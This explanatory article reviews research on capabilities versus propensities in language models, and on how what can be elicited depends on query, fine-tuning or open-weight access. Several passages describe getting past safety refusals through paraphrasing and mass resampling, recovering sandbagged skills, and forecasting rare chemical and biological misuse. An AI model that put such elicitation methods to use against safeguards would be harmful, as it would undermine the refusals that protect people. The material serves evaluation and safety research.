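# When does a skill an AI model rarely uses count as a capability? How the answer depends on who can modify the model

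## What is the difference between what a model can do and what it tends to do?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Companies build chatbots, coding assistants and autonomous agents on top of such models. Before a company releases a new model, the company and some government institutes test it for dangerous skills, such as finding exploitable flaws in software or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. The obvious test is to ask the model to do the task and grade its response. A poor grade can mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but rarely uses it because training has taught it to respond differently to that kind of request.

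On one view, whether a skill that a model hardly ever uses counts as a capability or just a very unlikely behaviour depends on what someone can do to the model. Someone who can only send it text has to work with the tendencies its training gave it, while someone who can train it further can change them, often with few resources. This view rests partly on facts about how much further training brings out and what resources that takes. It also proposes that "capability" should mean different things for different people, which a reader could reject while accepting the facts.

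*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends two standards for assessing models. For a model that anyone can download, assessors should ask what a well-resourced actor could get it to do with further training. For a model that stays on its owner's servers, they can assess the system as the owner runs it, with refusals and monitoring in place. Under this rule, the same model could get two different ratings, depending only on how its owner releases it.

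### How a model produces an answer

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that set how strongly each unit of its neural network affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, they run the network over a very large body of text for weeks or months, adjusting the weights when its predictions are wrong. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, often example requests paired with the responses the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, which are scored, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from a person's preferences or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs.

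Given some text, the trained network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Ordinary software then draws one token, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A "temperature" setting can sharpen or flatten the probabilities before the draw. Each token becomes part of the text the model continues from, so one early choice can redirect everything after it, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*.

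### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do under stated conditions, while a propensity is what it tends to do when people use it as it is. Nearly all the disagreement is about which conditions should count, since a model that fails when asked plainly may succeed with a better prompt, a thousand attempts or a day of extra training.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give both terms a mathematical form. They start from item response theory, the statistics behind many aptitude tests. A test-taker has a level θ, a question has a difficulty *b*, and the chance of success is

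P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises with the model's level θ. A model whose level equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With *a* = 1, a model two units above the difficulty succeeds about 88% of the time. θ is a capability because the chance of success only rises as θ increases.

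More of a propensity can hurt. Take a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth $15 on average, against $10 and $5 for the others. A reckless model goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, so success requires a level of risk aversion inside what the researchers call an "ideal band". Writing *l* and *u* for the band's lower and upper limits, they model success as

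P(success) = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ)).

The factor *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. For narrow bands, the researchers increase the slope *a* so that the chance stays near one half at each limit. If the upper limit is infinite, the last factor becomes 1, which leaves the capability formula. On this account, a capability is therefore a trait that a model cannot have too much of.

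Another of their examples shows why the distinction matters for testing. Suppose a model prefers red and must pick whichever of two pots holds more money. Even a slight preference for red makes it fail if the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, but only a strong preference makes it fail if the blue pot holds $200. Neither failure shows that the model is unable to compare two numbers.

To measure such traits, the team gave twelve models multiple-choice questions easy enough that lack of skill would not limit the results. They used system prompts, which are standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text, to push each model to seven levels of each of four traits: colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and a habit of answering beyond its knowledge. For most pairs of model and trait, the measured level followed the instructed one with a correlation of 0.9 or more. Among the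 exceptions was Nvidia's Nemotron, which barely moved on introversion (0.12). Adding propensities to capabilities also improved forecasts of which questions a model would get right on unfamiliar benchmarks, though only by about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A follow-up paper, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to 28 traits.

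The steering result is more relevant to unused skills than the forecasting result. The same weights behaved cautiously or recklessly depending on the text they were given, so a propensity belongs to a model in a given setting. But a preference for red is easy to override with instructions, and the study did not test whether a prompt can also bring out a skill that training has deliberately suppressed. The formulas also have trouble distinguishing a rarely used skill from a missing one, because estimates of θ come from counts of successes and failures. If a model has a skill but almost never uses it, its results on questions that need the skill will look like those of a model without it, and its estimated capability will be low.

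Risk assessors want to know both what a model can do and what it tends to do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for tests of dangerous capabilities and, separately, of the propensity to use them. General ability is a poor guide to propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' tendency towards unsafe behaviour was largely unrelated to their position on a popular ranking of general ability. The European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk, and it puts "lack of performance reliability" under propensities. Read literally, this suggests that a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has the capability but is unreliable. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition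 on which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", but it is unclear what trying means for a network.

### How a skill can go unused

Whether a model uses a skill depends on its selection policy, the trained pattern that determines which of its possible strategies it follows for a given input. The policy consists of the model's token probabilities. After a certain kind of request, the opening words of one approach are likely and those of another are rare. The policy need not be a separate part of the network.

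*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) describes a small experiment in which the policy is easy to see. The researchers taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic in a number system with scrambled labels. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, which suits working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The training examples assigned the two methods to problems at random, so the model also used them at random. It got about 80% of short problems right because it used the unsuitable method half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding only correct final answers, and accuracy rose to 95% or more. Most of the gain came from matching method to problem. Models that had seen only the forward method levelled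 off at about 60% on the longer problems, and those that had seen only the backward method at about 50%.

So the mixed model already had both methods, and its early score understated what they could achieve together. This was a toy setting with skills the researchers had planted, and the model used each method about half the time, so neither was rare. But the same process could make one rare. Suppose a model has two ways of handling a request and the grader favours one. Reinforcement learning makes that way more probable and the other less so, perhaps reducing it from one time in two to one in a thousand. This need not erase the computations that would carry out the rarer method if its opening words came up. Training a model to decline dangerous requests may work similarly, by making a refusal the likely opening.

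The outcome would be an unselected skill, which the weights support but the selection policy rarely or never uses. Experiments are needed to find out how common such skills are in real models. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) presents reasoning in base models as one example.

### Who can change what

Elicitation is any method, from prompting to training, meant to bring out a skill the model already has. The British AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that break a task into parts, tools such as a command line, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise one another. None of these techniques changes the model's weights. The protocol cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.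 The Institute adds that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources, so some may be able to use techniques that others can't.

Evaluators are limited more by their access to a model than by their skill. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box (some view of the internals, or fine-tuning on one's own data) and white-box (full access to the internals and to the training procedure). It combines these categories with how much the developer discloses about the model to define three levels, AL1 to AL3, and treats the time allowed for testing as a further dimension. The grey-box category needs splitting here because fine-tuning changes a model's selection policy, while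 reading its probabilities does not.

With query-only access, a person can change only the input. The selection policy assigns probabilities to strategies for every possible input, so a person can search for an input that makes the wanted strategy likely, as the graded system prompts did for risk aversion. They cannot change the probabilities for a given input. Evaluators with black-box access may have an advantage over customers, because Charnock and colleagues count access to "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have had no harmlessness training, as black-box access. An evaluator who queries such a version also sends only text, but its selection policy differs from that of the public version.

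Some providers also reveal token probabilities or let users control sampling. The probabilities can show that a model makes a choice one time in a thousand without the need for thousands of attempts, at least when the choice depends on a single token. Control over sampling lets users flatten the distribution, which makes rare tokens come up more often, including useless ones, but doesn't change the weights.

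Fine-tuning access lets a customer train a model further through the provider's service, without holding the weights. The customer supplies the examples and the provider runs the training, which changes the weights or a small set of add-on weights called an adapter. The customer's version of the model then has a different selection policy. The provider keeps some control. *Federated Foundation Language Model Post-Training Should Focus on Open-Source Models* (2025) notes that customers can use only the training options that the service exposes. Charnock and colleagues classify the freedom to write one's own loss function (the formula that defines what training treats as an error) as white-box access.

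Open weights let users modify a model without going through a provider. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose publisher supplies the complete weights and enough code to compute the full probability distribution for any input. Users can then apply any training method, including reinforcement learning, or edit the network's internals directly, and nobody can monitor what they do or take the model back.

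Not everyone who holds a model's weights can exploit them. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, who rely on published tricks; skilled developers with a single machine; professional teams; and well-resourced actors on a par with a model developer. An ordinary user who never trains the model is in much the same position as someone who can only query it and control sampling. But a professional team can alter a model and publish the result, which ordinary users then need only download.

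### A 20-step example

A hypothetical model is given a task with 20 steps, each of which requires a particular strategy. At each step, the model picks that strategy with probability 0.001, regardless of what happened at earlier steps. It always carries out the strategy correctly when it picks it, but a single failed step means the whole task fails. Can the model do the task?

Arguably the model can do the task, because its weights already support everything the task requires. But a person could run it for a very long time and never see it finish, which is a reason to say it can't. The assumptions favor saying it can, since a real model might also be clumsy at a strategy it uses so rarely. They don't settle the question, though, because they leave out who is running the model and what that person may do to it. Someone with training access can change the selection policy, while someone with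 query-only access has to take it as given.

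## Do trained models hold skills they rarely choose to use?

The model in the 20-step example had its skills by assumption, but researchers have to infer the skills of a real model. They have done this most thoroughly in mathematics. A base model, which has had only pre-training, gets few competition problems right. After reinforcement learning with a checker that marks final answers right or wrong, its score may double. The training could have taught the model new ways to reason, or changed the selection policy so that the model more often uses methods it already had. Researchers still disagree about how much of each happens.

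### What the training has to work with

GRPO, a widely used form of this training, takes a group of attempts at a problem and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, the model learns nothing from that group. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain a success, so the training mostly strengthens what the model already does fairly often.

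In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) showed this with a toy task in which models had to produce one particular line of film dialogue. A model that produced the line 3.5% of the time before training produced it 99.9% of the time afterwards. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that never produced the line before training still never produced it afterwards.

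The limit comes partly from the reward. The same team trained a model on a single problem from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised the success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%, while giving credit for each of five steps in the solution raised it to 92.2%. Some of the model's solutions differed from the one the researchers had. But someone had to know the five steps in advance, so the reward supplied part of the solution. Rewards for mathematics usually depend only on the final answer, and selection should matter most in that case.

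### Borrowing words from the trained model

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available model with four billion weights, on mathematics problems. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each, training raised the share of correct attempts from 10.00% to 19.32%. They tried to find where in the two models' text this gain arises.

They first checked whether the base model only needed to favour its high-probability responses more strongly. Power sampling, which does this for whole responses, did not consistently improve performance on AIME.

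The next experiment used the trained model to replace some of the base model's tokens. At each position, software compares the token that each model rates most probable given the text so far. If the two tokens match, the software draws the next token from the base model as usual. If they differ, it writes the trained model's token, and both models continue from there. Under this rule, the trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and accuracy rose to 18.44%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training (the 95% interval runs from 77% to 109%). On an easier set of problems, the rule recovered roughly 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

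*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes recovering the trained model's accuracy by replacing a small share of the base model's tokens with the trained model's. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports the reverse test, in which restoring the base model's tokens at a similarly small share of positions lowered the trained model's performance to the base model's level.

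In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all 1,920 responses began with the same replacement, "Alright", which is the trained model's usual first word. The base model often started calculating at once. When the researchers forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and gave it no other help, its accuracy rose to 13.23%, an increase that accounts for 35% of the gain. The exact figure is uncertain, since forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run.

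The later replacements added another 5.2 points. About three quarters of these replacements were ordinary changes of wording in the successful responses the team examined. Copying the trained model's more visible habits did not work. Accuracy fell to 4.48% when a fixed rule inserted "Wait", a word the trained model often writes before checking its work.

This result is weaker evidence about the base model's own skills than the 4% figure suggests. The base model wrote 96% of every solution, which suggests that it could do most of the work. But the trained model read every line and chose its tokens to suit the problem. Responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the trained model supplied roughly 250 per solution, enough that they could contain a good deal of knowledge the base model lacks. When the software used the base model's own first choice at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached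 only 14.74%. The base model's confidence indicated fairly well where training had changed the probabilities most, so its main difficulty was choosing the right token there. The "Alright" result is cleaner evidence of a skill the model has but rarely chooses to use, because a word that is the same for every problem can't contain a hint about any of them.

### Rebuilding a trained model from its base

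*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, describes a stricter test, in which the base model writes every word. The researchers recorded a trained model's internal activity, sentence by sentence, as it worked through problems. Software then sorted the sentences into 5 to 15 groups without predefined categories. Each group is meant to capture one kind of reasoning, such as checking an intermediate result or backtracking.

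For each group, the team searched for a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the base model towards that operation when added to its activity partway through the network. To solve a new problem, the base model generates the solution while the trained model processes the same text. If both models predict the same next token, the base model writes it. If they differ, the trained model's internal activity determines which vector to add, and the base model generates its next token with that vector added. The base model therefore has to carry out each operation itself, with the trained model determining only when to use it.

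Across three sets of mathematics problems, this steering recovered about 76% of the gap between base and trained model for four models trained by reinforcement learning alone. It recovered only 11% for four models trained by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions. The clearest comparison is between two models built from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. Both scored about 97% on grade-school word problems, compared with about 69% for the base. Steering raised the base model's score to 95.5% with vectors and timing from the reinforcement-learning version, but only to 78.4% with those from the distilled version.

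Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations its base model already has, and that distillation also adds or changes them. Their control tests support part of this conclusion. Adding a randomly chosen vector from the set recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap, and adding vectors in random directions made the base model worse.

The separation between timing and operations isn't complete, though. The team fitted the vectors to reproduce the trained model's tokens, and fitted a small extra network in the same way to set how strongly to apply them. On the two harder problem sets, 40% to 51% of the gap remained unexplained for the two largest reinforcement-learning models. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure for distillation may partly reflect a failure to find the right vectors.

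### Counting successes over many attempts

Both experiments relied on the trained model for help. Repeated sampling can reveal a base model's rare successes without it. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*,

and pass@k averages this over the problems. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 92% over 256 attempts. In a separate, larger run, Zhang and colleagues measured these shares of the 120 AIME problems:

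| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model | Base model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

With 256 attempts, the base model reached a correct answer on as many problems as the trained one. Some of those successes may be luck, since 256 random guesses at a whole number from 0 to 999 would include the right one about 23% of the time. The two models combined solved more problems than either alone. Their lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but their lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The researchers say these results do not show that training created reasoning paths the base model lacked.

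In other comparisons, the base model overtakes the trained one as *k* grows. Yue and colleagues drew attention to these crossovers in 2025 and took them as evidence that reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely. Two AIME problems show how a crossover can happen. The base model of ProRL, a small reasoning model, solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. Training therefore raised average accuracy on the pair from 11% to 41%, but the base model solved both problems at least once and ProRL solved only one.

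That example comes from *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026), which re-examines the statistics. The points on a pass@k curve all come from the same attempts, so a chance dip at one value of *k* also appears at nearby values, and separate error bars can't establish that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be reliably ahead at some *k* and reliably behind at a larger one, taking the whole curve into account. Of nine public models tested with output limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correction for the number of tests. These results don't refute the other crossovers, because the test can miss real ones. Yang calculates that the test on ProRL at 16,000 tokens had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the apparent size.

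The output limit matters because a response cut off before it gives an answer counts as wrong. If a trained model writes longer solutions than its base, a tight limit may hurt it most on hard problems, which decide the result at large *k*. The trained model could then fall behind because its responses were cut off, creating a false crossover. On programming tasks, Yang found that changing the limit reversed the result. With about 8,000 tokens, two trained models did better than their base on a single attempt and were never reliably behind it. A limit of about 2,000 tokens cut off 61% to 82% of their responses and 50% of the base model's, and the trained models fell behind at every *k* up to 64.

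A token limit can also hide a real crossover. On one set of 1,000 mathematics problems, a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the base model's responses but only 12% of those from DeepScaleR, another small reasoning model, and no crossover appeared. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the base model finished far more often, and a crossover appeared and passed Yang's test. Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 8,192 tokens, and their trained model's responses were about twice as long as the base model's, so the limit may have contributed to the tie at 256 attempts.

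On 1,060 new competition problems, with the longer limit, Yang confirmed crossovers for two models with 1.5 billion weights but not for two with 7 billion. A crossover means only that the base model solved more problems overall, so the trained model could still have some new skills. With 128 attempts per problem, DeepScaleR failed on 33 problems that its base model solved at least once, but Yang's figures imply that it also solved 12 that its base model did not. The base model might have solved those 12 with more attempts. Even 256 attempts will usually produce no successes on a problem, whether the chance of success on each attempt is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

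Yang also trained several copies of one small model and compared them with the original over as many as 4,096 attempts. All four copies trained with reinforcement learning ended slightly behind the original, although only one crossover met the full standard. A copy trained to imitate written solutions stayed ahead of the original throughout and ended up solving 24 more of the 3,000 problems. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that imitation can add something the base model lacks.

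### Agents that search and use tools

Results from agents, which take many steps and respond to what they find, are harder to explain by selection alone. *KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks's AI research team, describes agents that answer questions by searching large collections of documents. The team started from the model GLM 4.5 Air and trained one agent to write biomedical reports, using three rounds of reinforcement learning. After training, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher, on average, than the original model's best score in sixteen. The team argues that if training had only made existing answers more likely, the best score over many attempts should have stayed about the same.

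Sixteen attempts may be too few to tell. Zhang and colleagues' trained model was also well ahead at 16 attempts, but its lead had disappeared by 256. The measure is also different, because a report earns credit for each required fact it includes. A higher best score therefore means that the reports included more of those facts, and it doesn't measure how many problems went from unsolvable to solvable.

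The team did count problems in its second test, where the model had to identify a person or thing from several clues. The team left out of training the questions that the original model had failed in all sixteen attempts, yet the trained model answered 37.2% of them correctly at least once. Some of this would happen by chance. A model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing it sixteen times in a row, and a 28% chance of at least one success in the next sixteen attempts. The original model also often used up its 200 permitted steps without settling on an answer, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish.

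Much of the gain on this task came from better summarising of notes, which the agents have to do when they run out of room. When the trained agent did only the summarising and the original model did the searching, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.54, close to the 0.57 that the trained agent achieved alone. When the trained agent searched and the original model summarised, the score was 0.46. Better summarising could be a new skill or a more consistent use of an old one.

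Zhai and Shao (2026) examine large *k* more directly in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* In their experiments with tool-using agents, the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of a crossover. Imitation training on the same data reduced the range of tasks the agent could solve, so exposure to the data can't explain the gain. They argue that an agent can learn to combine steps into strategies that the base model would not assemble however often it tried. The imitation result conflicts with the advantage Yang found for imitation in mathematics, so neither reinforcement learning nor imitation seems to always add skills or always just select existing ones.

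### How far this establishes unselected skills

There is good evidence that base models have some mathematical skills they use less often than they could. Starting answers with one fixed word improved results, and the steering experiments recovered much of the improvement from training while the base model generated the text. It is less certain how much of the total gain comes from selecting skills the base model already has, because the experiments that recover most of the gain rely heavily on the trained model.

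These experiments mostly concern base models that have not yet learned to use a skill consistently. A model trained to avoid a skill may behave differently. In one of Yang's experiments, ProRL received the beginnings of its base model's correct solutions to nine problems that ProRL no longer solved. Given up to 128 tokens of a correct solution, it failed all 288 attempts. Even with 4,096 tokens, nearly a whole solution, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time. Clay and colleagues trained a copy of their model away from the correct answer to the AIME problem until the copy never gave it. Neither reward brought the answer back, though the copy's partial credit rose. A skill that training has suppressed can therefore be hard to recover, and these tests can't show whether the model still has it. Models with deliberately locked skills allow a more direct test, and measures of how much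 information training adds may help separate selection from learning.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where software can easily check thousands of answers and pre-training text contains many worked solutions. Dangerous tasks may be different. Making a biological weapon, for example, could depend on facts or practical details missing from the training text, and changing the selection policy would not supply them.

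## What can someone reach who can only send queries?

A person who can only send queries can look for an input that makes the model more likely to use a suppressed skill, though they cannot train the skill back into use. They can also try many times and keep the best result. How well these methods work depends largely on whether the person can recognise a success.

### Changing the input

Users can put solved examples in a prompt or let the model work longer. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares ways to recover skills a model is hiding, and separates prompting with examples from methods that change the weights.

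Even plain rewording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 309 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each. Some paraphrases changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the most effective of the 25 raised the estimated chance for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from about one in eight million to 28%. A probability like the 0.001 in the 20-step example therefore depends on the input as well as the model, and a user can raise it by finding a better input.

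Letting a model use more tokens helps on some tasks and hardly at all on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the British AI Security Institute gave models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores by about 12 percentage points on average, although the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely. On medical questions, a larger budget added almost nothing. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving as they approached the limit of 50 million tokens.

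*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar split within computer security. Larger budgets raised success on hacking exercises but did not meaningfully improve the analysis of logs for signs of an attack. In log analysis, agents often used the extra budget for more searches after they had missed the crucial clue.

Evaluators can't be sure they have found the best input. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) observes that new techniques have achieved a surprising amount without privileged access to a model, and that there is no clear point at which an evaluator has tried hard enough. Failing to find a good prompt is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists.

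### Trying many times

Suppose a user keeps the same input and simply repeats it, with a chance *p* of success each time. All *k* independent attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives the formula behind pass@k for the chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model shows a skill with probability *p* = 0.001 on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. For small *p*, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts. Someone with a short program could send 3,000 queries, but would need about three billion for the same chance of seeing a one-in-a-billion skill.

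Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the formula requires independent attempts, each with the same probability of success. It does not cover a user who reports an error and asks for a correction, since the next attempt then depends on the last. It also gives the wrong result if someone applies a model's average success rate to a whole set of problems. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, describes a model that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

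Sending the same request many times can also get past refusals. Angell and colleagues tested 313 harmful requests on five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

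These figures may be too high, because another model judged the answers. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, it would flag at least one answer in a set of 10,000 harmless ones 63% of the time. The experiment also measures refusal more than skill, and a small model that stops refusing may still lack the knowledge to be dangerous.

### Checking one step at a time

In the 20-step example, the chance of finishing in one go is 0.001^20, or 10^−60, so repeating the whole task is hopeless. But if the user can see after each step whether it worked, and can retry only that step, each step takes 1,000 queries on average and the whole task about 20,000. With 28,000 queries, the chance of finishing is about 95%.

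The next table shows how quickly the task gets harder as checks become less frequent. Each attempt covers all the steps up to the next check, and a failed attempt restarts from the previous check.

| When the user can check | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| After every step | 20,000 |
| After every 2 steps | 10 million |
| After every 4 steps | 5 trillion |
| Only at the end | 10^60 |

The model and its selection policy are the same in every row. If capability depends on what a given person can get from a model, then it depends on more than that person's level of access. Two people who can only send queries could get opposite results because one of them knows what a correct step looks like.

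Even with a better prompt, a user still needs checks along the way. If the prompt raised the chance of success at each step from 0.001 to 0.1, a user who could check every step would need about 200 queries, while one who could check only at the end would still need about 10^20 attempts.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows how far step-by-step correction can go in favourable conditions. The paper's system completed a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, in more than a million moves without an error. It asked for one move at a time, sampled several answers and accepted the first answer to lead all others by a set number of votes.

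Voting worked here because the right move was usually the most common answer. If a right answer with probability *p* competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

With a lead of three, voting picks the wrong answer about once in a million times when *p* = 0.99, but picks the right answer only about once in a billion times when *p* = 0.001. Voting strengthens whatever the selection policy already makes most likely, so it makes an unselected skill even harder to reach. The user needs some other way to tell that the rare answer is right.

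### When the check makes mistakes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that most fields have nothing as reliable as a proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs. Programmers' tests, for example, let some faulty programs through. More attempts produce more programs that pass, but the same proportion of them will be faulty, so even unlimited attempts can't raise accuracy above a certain limit.

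Iyengar gives a formula for this ceiling. Suppose a check accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability *f*, and the user picks at random from the accepted answers. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that the chosen answer is right approaches

τ*p* / (τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

This is a severe limit for rare skills. If *p* = 0.001 and a check accepts every right answer but also 1% of wrong ones, most of the answers that pass are wrong, because wrong answers are so common, and the ceiling is only 9%. If the user relied on this check at each of the 20 steps, their chance of getting every step right would be about 10^−21. If the check accepted only one wrong answer in 10,000, the ceiling would be 91% for one step and 15% for the whole task. So a useful check has to accept wrong answers much less often than the model produces right ones.

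Stroebl and colleagues add that extra attempts can leave a user worse off when a wrong answer does damage. On simple programming tasks, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when attempts cost nothing. Users with no separate way to check answers also miss many of the correct ones the model produces. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer for 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right for only about 43%.

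McFadyen and colleagues measured how much it helps a model to learn whether its answers are right. Models could submit answers repeatedly. In one version they were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other only that it had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, retrying added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On a set of software tasks, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks. The results without feedback overstate what a real user could achieve, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, while a user would have to know which one to keep.

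Query-only access is probably more useful for hacking than for biology, because an attacker can quickly see whether an exploit works. Someone following instructions for growing a dangerous organism might need days of laboratory work to learn that a step had failed, and might never find out which one.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A provider has to consider the behaviour that all its users together will elicit, but it can test only a tiny fraction of the queries they will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues proposed a way to extrapolate from small tests (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled response shows the behaviour in question. Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so they try to predict the highest elicitation probability among *n* queries, which they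 call the worst-query risk.

Their method takes the ten highest values in a test set and extends the trend. It converts each probability *p* into a score ψ = −log(−log *p*). For the highest scores, the statistics of extreme events suggest a straight line,

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and *a* and *b* come from the test data.

When the probabilities are written as powers of ten, the rule is that the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the method would predict about 10^−2.7 for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.8 for 100,000, which means the worst query in 100,000 would produce the behaviour about one time in 60.

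The researchers tested the method on machine-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their worst-query tests on these requests, 72% did. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error across those tests was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

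Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. This measurement takes little compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled responses and searched them for key terms, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries and that users do not adapt to the model's responses. A determined person would adapt, and Angell and colleagues' paraphrases suggest that this could change the odds enormously. The forecasts therefore apply better to a crowd of users than to one skilled user. Even if each query from the crowd has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a million queries will.

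### Measuring probabilities too small to sample

Such forecasts depend on knowing the elicitation probabilities of individual queries, and *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that plain sampling becomes impractical as a behaviour gets rarer. Angell and colleagues reduce the work with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires the model's weights, so an evaluator who has them can estimate with fairly few samples what an outsider would need many thousands of queries to find.

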